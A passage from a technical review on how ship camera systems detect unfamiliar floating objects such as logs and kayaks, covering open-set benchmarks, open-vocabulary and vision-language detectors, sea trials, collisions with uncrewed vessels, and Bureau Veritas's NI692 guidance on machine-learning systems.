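| OpenSARShip | Cargo ship | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing vessel | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

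Softmax confidence did worse than guessing in three of the six cases, where the classifiers tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones. Dropout did about as well as guessing throughout. This result may not hold for dropout in general, because Awais and colleagues applied it only in the small classifier, not in the large network beneath it.

The distance score was the best of the three in four cases, but its results ranged from 48% to 88%. Tankers were easy to pick out in one dataset and impossible in the other. Detection could fail even when the classifier was accurate on the known classes. With cargo ships left out of FUSARShip, the strongest classifier separated the other two classes with 92.6% balanced accuracy (the average over the classes), yet none of the scores reliably identified the cargo ships as unknown. Awais and colleagues suggest that an unknown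 class is hard to detect when its features lie close to those of a known class, however well the known classes separate from each other.

*OSR-ViT* (2024) reports a similar test on overhead photographs from a collection with 50 ship classes, using the "other" ship categories as the unknown class. A standard detector, Faster R-CNN, reached an AUROC of 70.6% with the energy score and 71.5% after training with synthetic outliers. The best design tested, which uses features from a very large pretrained network, reached 77.2%.

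Synthetic outliers added only one point, whereas VOS made a large difference to the GreenHopper classifier. These results don't conflict, because the networks and images differ. But they fit the concern about house numbers, which is that a method can get much better at rejecting things that look nothing like a ship while barely improving on odd ships.

In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) studied how a classifier handles rare types of vessel with little or no training data. They applied rejection methods to a vessel classifier, using synthetic overhead images. Synthetic images can make up for the shortage of real images of rare vessels, but they may lack the haze, spray and sensor noise that make vessels hard to tell apart in real images. The abstract gives no detection rates.

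All three studies use overhead images of ships, in which hull outlines are visible. From a ferry's deck, a distant vessel is a small shape against the shore. The GreenHopper data would allow the same kind of test from the water. One could train a system on six classes, leaving out "Human / Kayak", and count how many kayaks it reports as unknown.

### From single objects to whole scenes

Tests on single objects, such as those on SHIPS, use pictures of objects that have already been located, whereas on a ship the detector has to find them first. If the detector draws a box around 40 of 100 logs and the rejection score catches 69% of those, about 28 logs raise an alarm, 12 get a wrong label and 60 go unreported. An FPR95 measured on single objects covers only the rejection step, so it leaves out the 60 logs that the detector missed.

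Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MarUCOD*, built a system that covers the whole chain. It is meant for coastal defence, where the task is to find suspicious objects at sea without knowing in advance what they will be. It has three stages:

1. A pretrained detector runs at a low confidence threshold, so that it marks everything that looks like an object.
2. A segmentation network finds the land and removes the boxes there, such as those around ordinary objects on the shore.
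3. A last step sorts the remaining objects into known and unknown. It uses bisecting k-means, which groups data by repeatedly splitting one cluster into two. The step needs no examples of unknown objects.

The first stage can recover a log whose score was too low, but not one for which the detector proposes no region. The second stage removes most of the extra false alarms that a low threshold causes, but it also discards a correct box if the segmentation network misclassifies a swimmer near a pier as part of the shore.

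Yoon and colleagues report a high detection rate, very few false alarms and better results than the methods they used for comparison, but their abstract contains no figures. Their code is public, so others could test the system on LaRS or on footage with floating debris. Such a test should report how many objects are lost at each stage, because the low threshold, land filter and clustering step fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

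### Detectors that take their classes from text

Open-vocabulary detectors don't have a fixed set of classes. They learn from very large collections of images with descriptions. To find an object, they convert a region of the image and a phrase such as "floating log" into lists of numbers, and report a box if the two lists are similar enough. An operator can therefore add a class by typing a phrase, without collecting or labelling images.

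This makes the list easy to lengthen, but somebody still has to think of adding logs to it. A broad phrase such as "object in the water" avoids the need to name each object, but it may also match boats, buoys and waves.

In *CANSURF*, Aljundi, Elemam and colleagues (2026) tested two of these detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, on aluminium cans floating in water. Cans are no danger to ships, but they are small, shiny objects that few maritime datasets label. The test set has 900 images in which the cans take up less than 5% of the picture. For comparison, Aljundi and colleagues trained an ordinary detector, YOLOv11s, once on their own images of floating cans and once on about 4,000 pictures of cans in other settings.

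| Detector | Training on cans | Precision | Recall | F1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11s | Floating cans | 90% | 90% | 90% | 133.5 |
| YOLOv11s | Cans in other settings | 31% | 4% | 7% | 133.5 |
| YOLO-World | None for this test | 46% | 20% | 28% | 75.9 |
| Grounding DINO | None for this test | 9% | 20% | 12% | 1.9 |

Both open-vocabulary detectors missed four out of five cans. Grounding DINO also reported about ten false cans for each real one. Adding synonyms such as "soda can" to the prompt improved YOLO-World's recall by only about 5%.

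The 90% for the specially trained detector is probably too high. The team filmed mostly in swimming pools, and frames from the same videos ended up in both the training and validation images. If the test images also come from those videos, the detector had already been trained on much the same cans in the same water. YOLO-World, with no special training, did better than the detector trained on thousands of cans that weren't afloat. So a general detector may be the better choice when no images exist of the right object in the right surroundings, though it still performs poorly.

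Aljundi and colleagues consider Grounding DINO too slow for a small clean-up boat. Processing speed may matter less on a ferry. If a ferry can carry a similar graphics processor and so process 1.9 images per second, it moves less than three metres between images at ten knots.

Ordinary vessels are much easier for these methods, because the general training images contain many of them. *Persistent Metric-Semantic Maritime Scene Memory from Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs* (2026) applies OpenGraph, a mapping system developed for roads, to recordings of vessels along two banks, without any maritime training. The system found 36 of 42 vessels on the north bank and 46 of 50 on the south bank, but it recorded about half of them as multiple objects, with an average of two entries per vessel. Two entries for one moored boat are mostly harmless for collision avoidance, but they would cause problems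 for software that counts or tracks boats.

Detectors do worse on less common objects. *InstructSAM* (2025) includes a test on 74 drone images of harbours and shores, in which people had marked boats, docks, boat lifts, jet skis and cars. The open-vocabulary detector LAE-DINO found only boats. It had trouble even with docks and cars, although its training had covered similar objects.

A long list of phrases also causes confusion. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors on aerial images with 80 classes, most of them not maritime. The best reached an F1 score of 27.6%. Cutting the list to about three classes per test improved results 15-fold. That figure must refer to another detector or measure, because a 15-fold increase from 27.6% would exceed 100%. Adding synonyms or a description of the setting to the prompts hardly helped.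 If the same holds at sea, an operator who lists every kind of debris they can think of may make the detector worse at finding all of them.

Text can also help a detector with classes it already knows. *RampWatch* (2026) presents YOLO-TG, which combines image features with encoded text prompts. On the Singapore Maritime Dataset, it raised recall from YOLOv11's 57% to 69% and precision from 76% to 91%, with particular gains for small or rare classes such as kayaks. These results concern known objects that the detector often misses, and don't show how it would handle an object outside its trained classes, such as a log.

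### General vision-language models

Chat models that accept images, known as vision-language models, can describe objects that no maritime dataset lists. In *MARINER*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models name and locate vessels from 63 categories, including in fog, ice, darkness and waves.

Naming vessels was easier than locating them. GPT-4.1 named 83.3% of vessels correctly, about the same as human experts (82.5%), but the boxes it drew around civilian vessels had an average precision of only 9.1%. On the same measure, Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 48.5% and the human experts 87.5%. Over all categories, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 59.4%, below the experts' 68.3%. The gap between models is also very large. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their successors may well do better.

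The way Liao and colleagues made their benchmark is also evidence, because the detectors' output needed checking by hand even when the only question was whether something was a ship. They used Grounding DINO and YOLO to draw the first boxes, but labelled every box "ship" because they didn't trust the detectors to distinguish types of vessel. Experts then added ships that were tiny or mostly hidden and deleted boxes around breaking waves and port structures.

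MARINER covers types of ship, not swimmers or debris. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested smaller models that can run on a drone or boat by asking about vessels, sailboats, people and port activity. Most models gave the same answers about vessels. People at a distance were the hardest case in simulation, and two of the models often gave uncertain answers. An uncertain answer is better than a confident "no", but it doesn't locate the person.

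General models may find open water best when given a very short list of classes. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) applies several of them to coastal scenes without further training. Nearly all needed the same workaround of segmenting only water and sky and counting every other pixel as land. The class-agnostic networks take a similar approach, but this test concerned shorelines rather than obstacles. SAM 3 did not need the workaround, but it was among the largest and most computationally demanding models in the comparison.

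### Unusual objects and dangerous ones

A rejection score measures how much an object differs from the training data, not how dangerous it is. An inflatable flamingo and a waterlogged tree trunk can both have a high energy score, though only the trunk can damage a propeller. Conversely, a burning motorboat may pass as known because it looks familiar. MarUCOD's land filter removes some irrelevant alarms, but not alarms about harmless, unfamiliar objects on the water.

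Unfamiliar waters can also cause known objects to be flagged as unknown. Awais and colleagues found that distance scores helped little in detecting when one known class was mistaken for another, and suggest that the scores respond mainly to a change in the data as a whole. A ferry that moves to another port might therefore flag many of the local fishing boats. The threshold that accepted 95% of known objects in the original waters no longer does so, and an operator can't tell from the score whether the object is new or only the light has changed.

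Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, argue that the right response sometimes depends on what a scene means. For example, a diver-down flag is a small object that a vessel could otherwise pass closely, but it indicates people under the water. In their system, Semantic Lookout, a fast monitor first compares the camera image with earlier experience. When the monitor raises an alert, a vision-language model receives the image with several short, numbered paths drawn on it and selects either a path or holding position. A human operator can take over at any time.

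In tests on 40 harbour scenes, people judged the system's choices better than those of rules based only on geometry, and the system kept a greater distance from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds scored nearly as well on scene understanding as slower ones. However, a vessel at ten knots covers about 50 metres in ten seconds, so the method is better suited to avoiding a fire across the harbour than a log just ahead.

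Forty scenes are too few to establish how often the model would choose badly. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the fast monitor at sea is also limited, and a scene that triggers no alert never reaches the vision-language model. The numbered paths depend on eWaSR, the compact segmentation network, to mark where the water is. If eWaSR labels a floating log as water, one of the paths may run across it, and the vision-language model would have to detect the log in the image by itself.

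## Evidence from trials at sea and accidents

In a benchmark, annotators mark every obstacle before anyone scores the detector. A trial on a working ship also exposes the detector to spray on the lens, vibration and whatever drifts past, but nobody has a complete list of the objects that were there. The people running the trial therefore need another record of those objects to calculate recall.

### Orca AI on a container feeder

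In 2026, Lloyd's Register assessed a camera system made by Orca AI on a feeder, a small container ship that serves larger ports. According to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, the ship sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta, via Bar in Montenegro. It passed through the Strait of Messina, congested waters near ports, the Marsaxlokk anchorage and open sea. The voyage would take about 55 hours at 15 knots.

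Orca AI's sensor head, the SeaPod, sits on top of the bridge and combines daylight and thermal cameras. The company says it identifies and classifies objects and estimates their distance in real time. An assessor from Lloyd's Register, Han Beng Koe, sailed on the ship and gave feedback on the system's performance and usability. The assessment compared the system with "established navigation references" and combined precision and recall with the crew's opinions.

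Computer Weekly doesn't report the scores, how many objects the ship met, how many of them were small craft, or how far away they were when the system first marked them. Koe says that the trial clearly indicates the technology's potential, which is a judgement rather than a measured rate. Orca AI's co-founder, Dor Raviv, says that more than 1,200 vessels use the system and that they are evidence of earlier and more accurate detection, but the number of users doesn't measure accuracy.

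The choice of reference matters most for small objects. Computer Weekly doesn't name the references, but on a merchant ship they would normally include radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Kayaks and logs don't transmit AIS signals and return weak radar echoes, so these references are least reliable for them. Orca AI designed its system partly to detect such close, faint targets, which conventional equipment can miss and where the system is supposed to help most.

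Suppose a ship passes 200 vessels with AIS and 20 kayaks without it. The detector finds 190 of the vessels and five of the kayaks. Measured against AIS, its recall is 95%, and the five kayaks count as false alarms. Its true recall is 89% overall and 25% for kayaks.

An independent record by a human lookout would reveal some of these errors. If the detector finds 40 small craft and the lookout finds 50, with 30 on both lists, the detector's recall is about 30 / 50 = 60%, and the total number of small craft is about 40 / 0.6 = 67. The two lists contain 60 different craft, which leaves about seven that neither noticed. This method assumes that the detector and the lookout miss objects independently. Both have trouble with low, dark logs, so the true number of objects that both miss is probably higher.

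### SAFEMATE on the Moss–Horten ferry

SAFEMATE was a Norwegian research project that ran from 2021 to 2026. Its partners were the classification society DNV, two Kongsberg companies, the ferry operator Torghatten and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They built a system that warns navigators of uncharted obstacles and tested it in bridge simulators and on the ferry Bastø VI, which crosses the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten.

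DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* describes the prototype, which combined cameras, radar and AIS and used machine learning only to detect and classify objects. Conventional, deterministic software then calculated a route in line with the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions. This division makes the route advice easier to check, but the route software cannot account for a floating log that the detector misses. Combining sensors can also cause errors, such as one vessel appearing as two.

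The ferry logged hundreds of gigabytes of data a day, and the project compared them with what the navigator did. A navigator's actions are a useful reference for route advice but a poor one for detection. If the navigator held course, there may have been no kayak, a kayak safely to one side, or a kayak that the navigator missed. If the system missed it too, the comparison shows no error.

The simulator experiments focused instead on how navigators and autonomous systems work together, according to *SAFE Maritime Autonomous TEchnology*, a summary by the project's funder, the Research Council of Norway. A simulator can present the same dangerous encounter to many navigators without risk, but it can't show how often cameras on the Oslofjord detect a real log.

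Neither account gives a detection rate for any kind of object, and neither does DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*, which describes the finished project. The funder's page lists no publications, but its summary mentions conference presentations, so figures may exist elsewhere. Without them, the tests show that the partners could install such a system on a ferry in service and that it gave navigators advice they could evaluate, but they don't show how often the system missed objects such as kayaks.

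The fixed route would suit a test across seasons, because the ferry passes the same shore with the same cameras all year.

### A buoy at night and a light behind the waves

Trials with small objects are more informative when the organisers put the objects in the water themselves, because they then know where each one is. The German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH) included one such object in its field tests in the German Bight in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* (Schmid, Portier and Herrmann, 2024) describes the tests, which compared an AI-supported camera system with the night vision equipment already on the ships.

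In one test, the crew had to find a buoy at night, following a procedure from ISO 16273, a standard for night vision equipment. Even an observer who concentrated continuously struggled to make out the buoy on the screen. The AI system, SEA.AI's Sentry, could highlight possible objects for the crew to check against radar and AIS. BSH concluded that automatic detection would help crews at night, when watching a screen is tiring. The evidence consists of observations and example images, with no hit or miss rates.

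In the tests, the light on a man-overboard device disappeared behind waves, rain and spray, and was sometimes visible for only a split second. Single photographs don't capture this difficulty. If the light appears for 0.2 seconds and the detector processes two images a second, there is a 40% chance that an image shows it. At five or more images a second, at least one will, though the detector may still fail to recognise the light. BSH expects the same problem with other small objects that send no constant signal, such as half-submerged containers and whales, but doesn't report testing the system on them.

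People in the water are also small in the image. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a head 25 centimetres wide is about five pixels across at 100 metres and one pixel across at 500. marineforum, a German maritime publication, notes that existing systems can't always tell a person from interference at this size. In December 2024, BSH and the German sea rescue service agreed to test improved sensors and software at sea with people swimming. They also considered using such systems on merchant ships to report tree trunks, containers and life rafts. A test with swimmers would give the most direct evidence, especially if the organisers recorded every pass and the distance at which the system first reported the person.

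Makers already advertise systems that recognise floating debris and people in the water. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) lists both among the things SEA.AI's technology identifies and classifies, but gives no detection rates. BSH surveyed 26 camera systems in 2023 and found that 15 had AI-based object detection. As of 2024, it knew of no independent comparison of the devices on the market, and it warned that product descriptions might be biased because they serve as marketing.

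### How many kayaks a trial needs

The calculation for untested ports works for kayaks too. If a detector misses a share p of them, it finds all n kayaks in a trial with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Therefore, 300 independent encounters without a miss show a miss rate below about 1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss raises the number of encounters needed by more than half.

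| Misses in the trial | 95% upper bound | Encounters to show a rate below 1% | Encounters to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

A single merchant voyage can't come close to these numbers. If a feeder meets one kayak every 100 hours, it needs 30,000 hours at sea, or almost three and a half years without a stop, to meet 300. A voyage of 55 hours might include one. Finding that one kayak would show, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 95%. (The exact formula applies here, since 3/n works only for larger trials.)

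Video makes a trial look larger than it is. A kayak that stays in view for a minute appears in 900 frames at 15 frames per second. If the detector marks it in every frame, 3/900 suggests a miss rate below 0.33%. But all 900 frames show the same kayak in the same light, so they count as one encounter. A standard formula estimates roughly how many independent observations such data are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

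Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per encounter, and ρ measures how alike the results are within an encounter, from 0 (no more alike than results from different encounters) to 1 (identical). With 100 kayaks, 900 frames of each and ρ = 0.5, the 90,000 frames provide about as much information as 200 independent observations.

Three hundred staged passes by one red kayak on calm afternoons show little about how well a system would detect a grey kayak in choppy water. A better trial would vary the boats, paddlers, waves and direction of the sun. At 20 passes a day, 300 passes take 15 days and 3,000 take 150.

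The trial also needs a rule for what counts as a detection. At 15 knots, a ship covers 100 metres in 13 seconds, so a first detection at that distance may come too late for a large vessel to turn. If the trial counts any detection before the kayak passes, a detector can score 100% and still be of no use for avoiding collisions. The organisers should set a minimum detection distance in advance, based on how quickly the ship can turn or stop.

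A fleet meets kayaks much faster than one ship does. Orca AI says that 1,200 vessels use its system. If each met one kayak a month, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in two and a half months. Kayaks that the system missed would be hard to find, because an archive of its alerts contains only those it detected. Someone would have to search a random sample of the full recordings, including hours without any alert.

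Comparing a detector with a human lookout also takes many encounters. Suppose both watch the same 100 staged passes. In eight of them only the detector finds the kayak in time, and in three only the lookout does. In the other 89, either both find it in time or neither does, so only the 11 passes where they differ help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. Small craft need to be counted separately, because hundreds of ferries that both find easily would hide a difference on kayaks.

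### Collisions with uncrewed vessels

The most thoroughly investigated of the recent collisions happened on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024. A 45-foot motorboat ran into a SeaTrac SP-48, an uncrewed, surfboard-shaped research vessel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating. The boat's operator suffered minor injuries, and the research vessel was a total loss. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

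The SP-48 was holding its position automatically, returning to set waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess traffic and choose a manoeuvre, and it had no horn or other audible signal to warn an approaching boat. A remote pilot on shore monitored it only passively. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the pilot was working from home and that the vessel's navigation cameras were off. The NTSB concluded that the vessel had no proper lookout.

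Failures of perception on both vessels thus helped cause the accident, but no learned detector misjudged an unknown object. The motorboat's operator had little chance of spotting a hull that rose one foot above the water in three-foot waves. At about 20 knots, he would have had ten seconds before reaching it if he had seen it 100 metres away. His radar and AIS were off, which the rules allow for a boat of that size. Schuler writes that the radar and AIS on typical recreational boats in the area were unlikely to detect the SP-48, but The Maritime Executive says that AIS would have shown its position.

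The collision also suggests that uncrewed vessels may become unknown objects to detectors on other ships as more of them enter service. This one was shaped like a surfboard and barely showed above the waves, and few maritime datasets are likely to include such craft. The NTSB recommended that NOAA test how well its vessels can be detected by the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet. Those tests could include ships with learned detectors.

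A similar accident happened off the British coast on 19 September 2025, when the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend, which takes workers to offshore wind turbines, collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm. Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* reports that the Marine Accident Investigation Branch opened an investigation. This doesn't establish whether perception was a cause or what either vessel's sensors had detected.

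CHIRP, a British programme for reporting incidents in confidence, describes an accident near a wind farm in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The crew transfer vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew didn't see the low uncrewed vessel, which sank at once. The report doesn't name the vessels, but this may well be the Greater Gabbard collision, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate accidents. Perception was a factor here too, but the account describes a failure by the crew, not by a detector.

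CHIRP also reports a near miss involving an uncrewed vessel in a busy port. It draws attention to the limited room to manoeuvre and the number of other vessels, and reminds everyone involved to keep a lookout and act early. It doesn't attribute the near miss to the vessel's software failing to recognise an object.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No accident in these accounts was attributed to an object that was unknown to a learned detector. This offers little reassurance, because few ships have relied on such detectors alone around objects like logs and kayaks. On most ships that carry them, a crew also keeps watch.

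Suppose a detector misses one kayak in five and the crew, independently, misses one in 200. Together they miss one kayak in 1,000. If the ship meets 500 kayaks that it would hit without taking action, the detector misses about 100 of them, yet the chance that the ship hits none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A record with no collisions is therefore the most likely outcome even with a detector this poor. An operator who removed the crew on the strength of that record could expect about 100 collisions in the next 500 such encounters.

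Accident reports alone also can't give accident rates. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Investigation into the LOUISE S (O.N. 513659)* concerns a towing vessel that collided with a kayak on the Ohio River in June 2024, killing one person. Nobody counts the kayaks that towing vessels pass safely, so the report can't show how often such collisions happen. For the same reason, accident reports can't show whether ships with learned detectors have accidents more or less often than other ships.

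Many failures would never lead to an investigation. A ship that strikes a log may suffer only a scratched hull or a damaged propeller, and its crew may never learn what it hit. Even after a serious accident, investigators can attribute it to an unknown object only if the vessel stored its camera images and the detector's output, and if the maker discloses which classes the detector was trained on. On Lake Erie, the video recording was also off.

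## What classification societies' documents ask of learned detectors

Few ships have relied on learned detectors alone, so nobody can yet judge a new detector by its accident record. A classification society has to judge it from paperwork and tests before it enters service. The society's published documents set out what the maker should submit.

### Which documents are binding

An owner who wants a ship classed agrees by contract to meet the society's rules. Societies also offer optional class notations for special equipment or abilities, and a ship that carries a notation must meet its requirements. DNV's notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) are of this kind. The Mover's *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping* (2025) reported their launch in January 2025.

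Guidelines, guidance notes and recommended practices describe how a society would assess a system, or how it advises a maker to build and test one. They are not binding until a contract or rule refers to them. DNV has a class guideline for autonomous ships, CG-0264, first published in 2018 and since updated, and two recommended practices from 2023, RP-0665 and RP-0671. The French society Bureau Veritas published a new guidance note, NI692, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems*, in October 2025.

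Governments decide whether a ship may sail under their flag, and they negotiate common rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, is also non-mandatory for now. Many governments let classification societies inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf, so one society may apply both its own documents and IMO's to the same ship.

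### The 18 items in NI692

Bureau Veritas addresses its recommendations to two parties, which may be the same company. The provider develops the learned system, and the deployer adapts, operates and supervises it. Between them they should submit 18 items:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Operational description | Operational context; functional analysis; human oversight and automation; roles and responsibilities |
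| Risk management | Risk assessment; mitigation layers; bias assessment; impact assessment; reassessment |
| Data | Collection; preprocessing |
| Model development | Design; evaluation |
| System development | Validation; technical environment; implementation |
| Operation | Monitoring; maintenance |

If a system combines several learned models, the recommendations apply to each one. In a multi-stage system such as MarUCOD, this would help show which stage misses a floating log. The note doesn't cover language models, so it probably covers only part of a system like Semantic Lookout, in which a vision-language model chooses the ship's path.

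Bureau Veritas defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs broadly enough to cover both unknown objects and unfamiliar waters, and warns that they may make outputs unreliable. Its note also defines a "silent failure", in which a model fails without any error, alert or detectable anomaly. A detector that draws no box around a floating log fails silently. Bureau Veritas suggests human supervision and alert mechanisms as remedies, but the detector's output gives no sign of the missed log, so the alert would have to come from a person or a separate sensor.

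### Operating conditions

The operational context has three parts. The concept of operations describes the system's purpose, its limits and how people might misuse it. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions for safe use. The operational envelope covers both normal operation and a degraded state, in which a fault or bad weather impairs the system but the ship can safely continue. If the ship leaves the envelope, it enters a fall-back state, such as manual control. If the fall-back measures also fail, emergency procedures begin.

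Bureau Veritas gives the example of a ship that navigates itself under human supervision. Its operational design domain (ODD) requires more than two nautical miles of visibility, no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles, and at least 90% data coverage from the sensors. It excludes polar regions and zero visibility but allows ports, busy routes and international waters.

A ship can measure these conditions or look them up. Floating objects are harder to specify, and the example lists only "vessels" and "obstacles" as the moving objects the system can handle. It gives no minimum size and doesn't mention swimmers or debris. The example also lists four foreseeable malfunctions: misclassified objects, late detection, lost data and delayed data. It doesn't list objects that the detector never reports, although this was the most common failure in general image tests with unknown objects.

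Real submissions can be more precise than this example. A society could ask the maker to list every known class, the smallest object in each, and the distance at which the detector should find it. NI692 allows such a list but doesn't specifically call for one.

### Training data

Training data should represent the real operating conditions "as far as possible". Bureau Veritas asks for a record of where each dataset came from, why the developers chose it, how they processed it and what biases it may have. People with relevant expertise should label the data and, where practicable, check one another's work.

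The sample record describes 50,000 labelled images for detecting vessels and obstacles, most of them taken in daylight, and includes a warning that the model may be less accurate at night. A careful reviewer would question the stated reason for choosing the dataset, which is that it suits ship detection in high-resolution remote sensing images. Such images show ships from above, whereas a camera on the bridge shows them from the side, often against the shore.

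The training set should also share no instances with the test and validation sets. The note doesn't go further and require all data from a voyage to stay on the same side of the split.

Bureau Veritas suggests correcting unrepresentative data by making the training data resemble real conditions and by using augmentation or oversampling, which shows the network rare examples more often. Augmentation and oversampling can help when kayaks are rare in the training data, but they don't add logs to a collection that has none.

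### What an OOD accuracy of 0.82 measures

The provider should evaluate a model on eight points, including performance, robustness, confidence and security. For each, the provider chooses one or more metrics, justifies them, sets a minimum or maximum score and reports the results. A sample report contains these figures:

| Measure | Required | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of predicted and true boxes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
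| Accuracy on deliberately altered images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OOD accuracy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

These numbers only illustrate how to fill in a report. Bureau Veritas doesn't require an OOD accuracy of 0.80 from real detectors.

The altered images come from a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. This tests resistance to tampering and to one kind of noise. Rain, glare and spray change an image in other ways, so a good score is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in those conditions.

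In every row, the mean meets the requirement but the lowest score doesn't. The sample applies the limit to the mean for box overlap, but doesn't specify whether it does so for OOD accuracy or explain what the mean covers. Suppose the scores came from five harbours, at 0.76, 0.82, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.84. The mean is 0.82, yet on a ship based in the first harbour, the detector would fall short of the limit every day. A limit on the lowest score would protect that ship better.

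The sample doesn't give the number of test cases either. With 100 independent cases, an observed accuracy of 0.82 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.075, so the true accuracy could easily be below 0.80. Showing with 95% confidence that it is above 0.80 would take about 1,000 cases.

A more basic problem is that OOD accuracy counts correct answers in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't measure whether the detector notices unknown objects. Consider two detectors in an unfamiliar harbour with 1,000 vessels and buoys and 20 floating logs:

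| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels and buoys labelled correctly | 840 of 1,000 | 790 of 1,000 |
| Logs reported as "unknown object" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Accuracy over all 1,020 objects | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Detector A meets a minimum score of 0.80 although it detects none of the logs, while detector B detects all of them and fails. The result is the same if the logs are left out of the count, because A then scores 0.84 and B scores 0.79.

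The sample report defines accuracy as correct predictions divided by all predictions. This is a reasonable measure for a classifier that must label every image, but a detector makes no prediction about an object it misses, so the missed object may not count. A detector that reported only the 100 easiest vessels and labelled 90 of them correctly would score 0.90.

Recall on objects left out of the training data, such as logs and rafts, would directly measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar objects. One count would include objects the detector reports under any label, and a second would include those it correctly reports as unknown. Under NI692, providers choose and justify their own metrics, so they could include both counts.

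### Validation on the ship and the limits of the note

After the provider's evaluation, the deployer should validate the system on data from actual use. Bureau Veritas's note lists trials under expected conditions, tests of the degraded and fall-back states, and tests under expected and unexpected environmental, geographical and operational constraints. The last of these comes closest to a test in new waters. The note sets no minimum number of ports, voyages or encounters with small craft.

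The sample validation report gives precise results for operator takeover but includes no test of how the detector responds to an unfamiliar object. When an operator takes over, the system must respond within one second, and it takes 0.78 seconds on average and 0.95 at most. Takeover is easier to test because a team can repeat the test hundreds of times in an afternoon, while testing the detector on unfamiliar objects requires a boat, a crew and a supply of objects.

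Bureau Veritas's document does not cover integrating learned systems into larger ones, although it says validation should include a check of compatibility with the broader system. This matters because a detector can prevent a collision only if the tracking and steering software act on its output. Suppose a detector marks a log in half of all frames, and the tracker ignores any object that isn't detected in five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that the log is detected in all of any given five frames is only 3% (0.5⁵). The detector and tracker may each meet their own specifications, yet together they could report the log too late.

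### Confidence scores and automatic safeguards

In its note, Bureau Veritas says the provider should evaluate confidence and gives "uncertainty estimation" as an example of how. The note doesn't name a measure of calibration or distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so a provider could report average confidence without showing that the detector is calibrated.

During operation, automatic safeguards should respond in seven situations:

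- scores measured in use fall outside the agreed limits
- input data are of poor quality
- input data are missing
- someone uses the system outside its intended domain
- an operator halts the system
- the system shuts down
- the system detects an anomaly or unexpected behaviour

For each situation, the deployer defines how to detect it, whom to notify and what the system should do, such as enter a degraded state or suspend autonomous actions.

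Fog or a dirty lens could trigger the safeguard for poor input data, but a floating log that the detector labels "boat" with 95% confidence would trigger no safeguard unless the deployer has added an open-set method to detect anomalies.

A sample operating log covers an hour in heavy rain. The minimum required confidence is 80%, and the lowest score in that hour is 81%. However, a detector that discards every box scoring below 80% would always meet this requirement, however many real objects it discarded. The log also gives an error rate of at most 0.07, against a limit of 0.08. Calculating an error rate requires the right answers, which a ship at sea doesn't have. Radar, AIS or a lookout could supply some of them, but the note doesn't give the source of the sample's figure.

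The deployer proposes the limits for these scores, and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. It gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a limit it might find insufficient. The note states this right for scores measured in use, but not for the provider's earlier evaluation, where the 0.80 appears. The deployer also proposes the metrics, so the society could reject a proposal that has no measure for unknown objects.

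Deployers may also specify situations that justify exceeding the limits, such as heavily blurred or partly cropped images. Such exceptions are sensible in image analysis ashore, but at sea an exception for blur could remove the safeguard when it is most needed, because the spray and rain that blur images also limit what the crew can see.

### Drift and new waters

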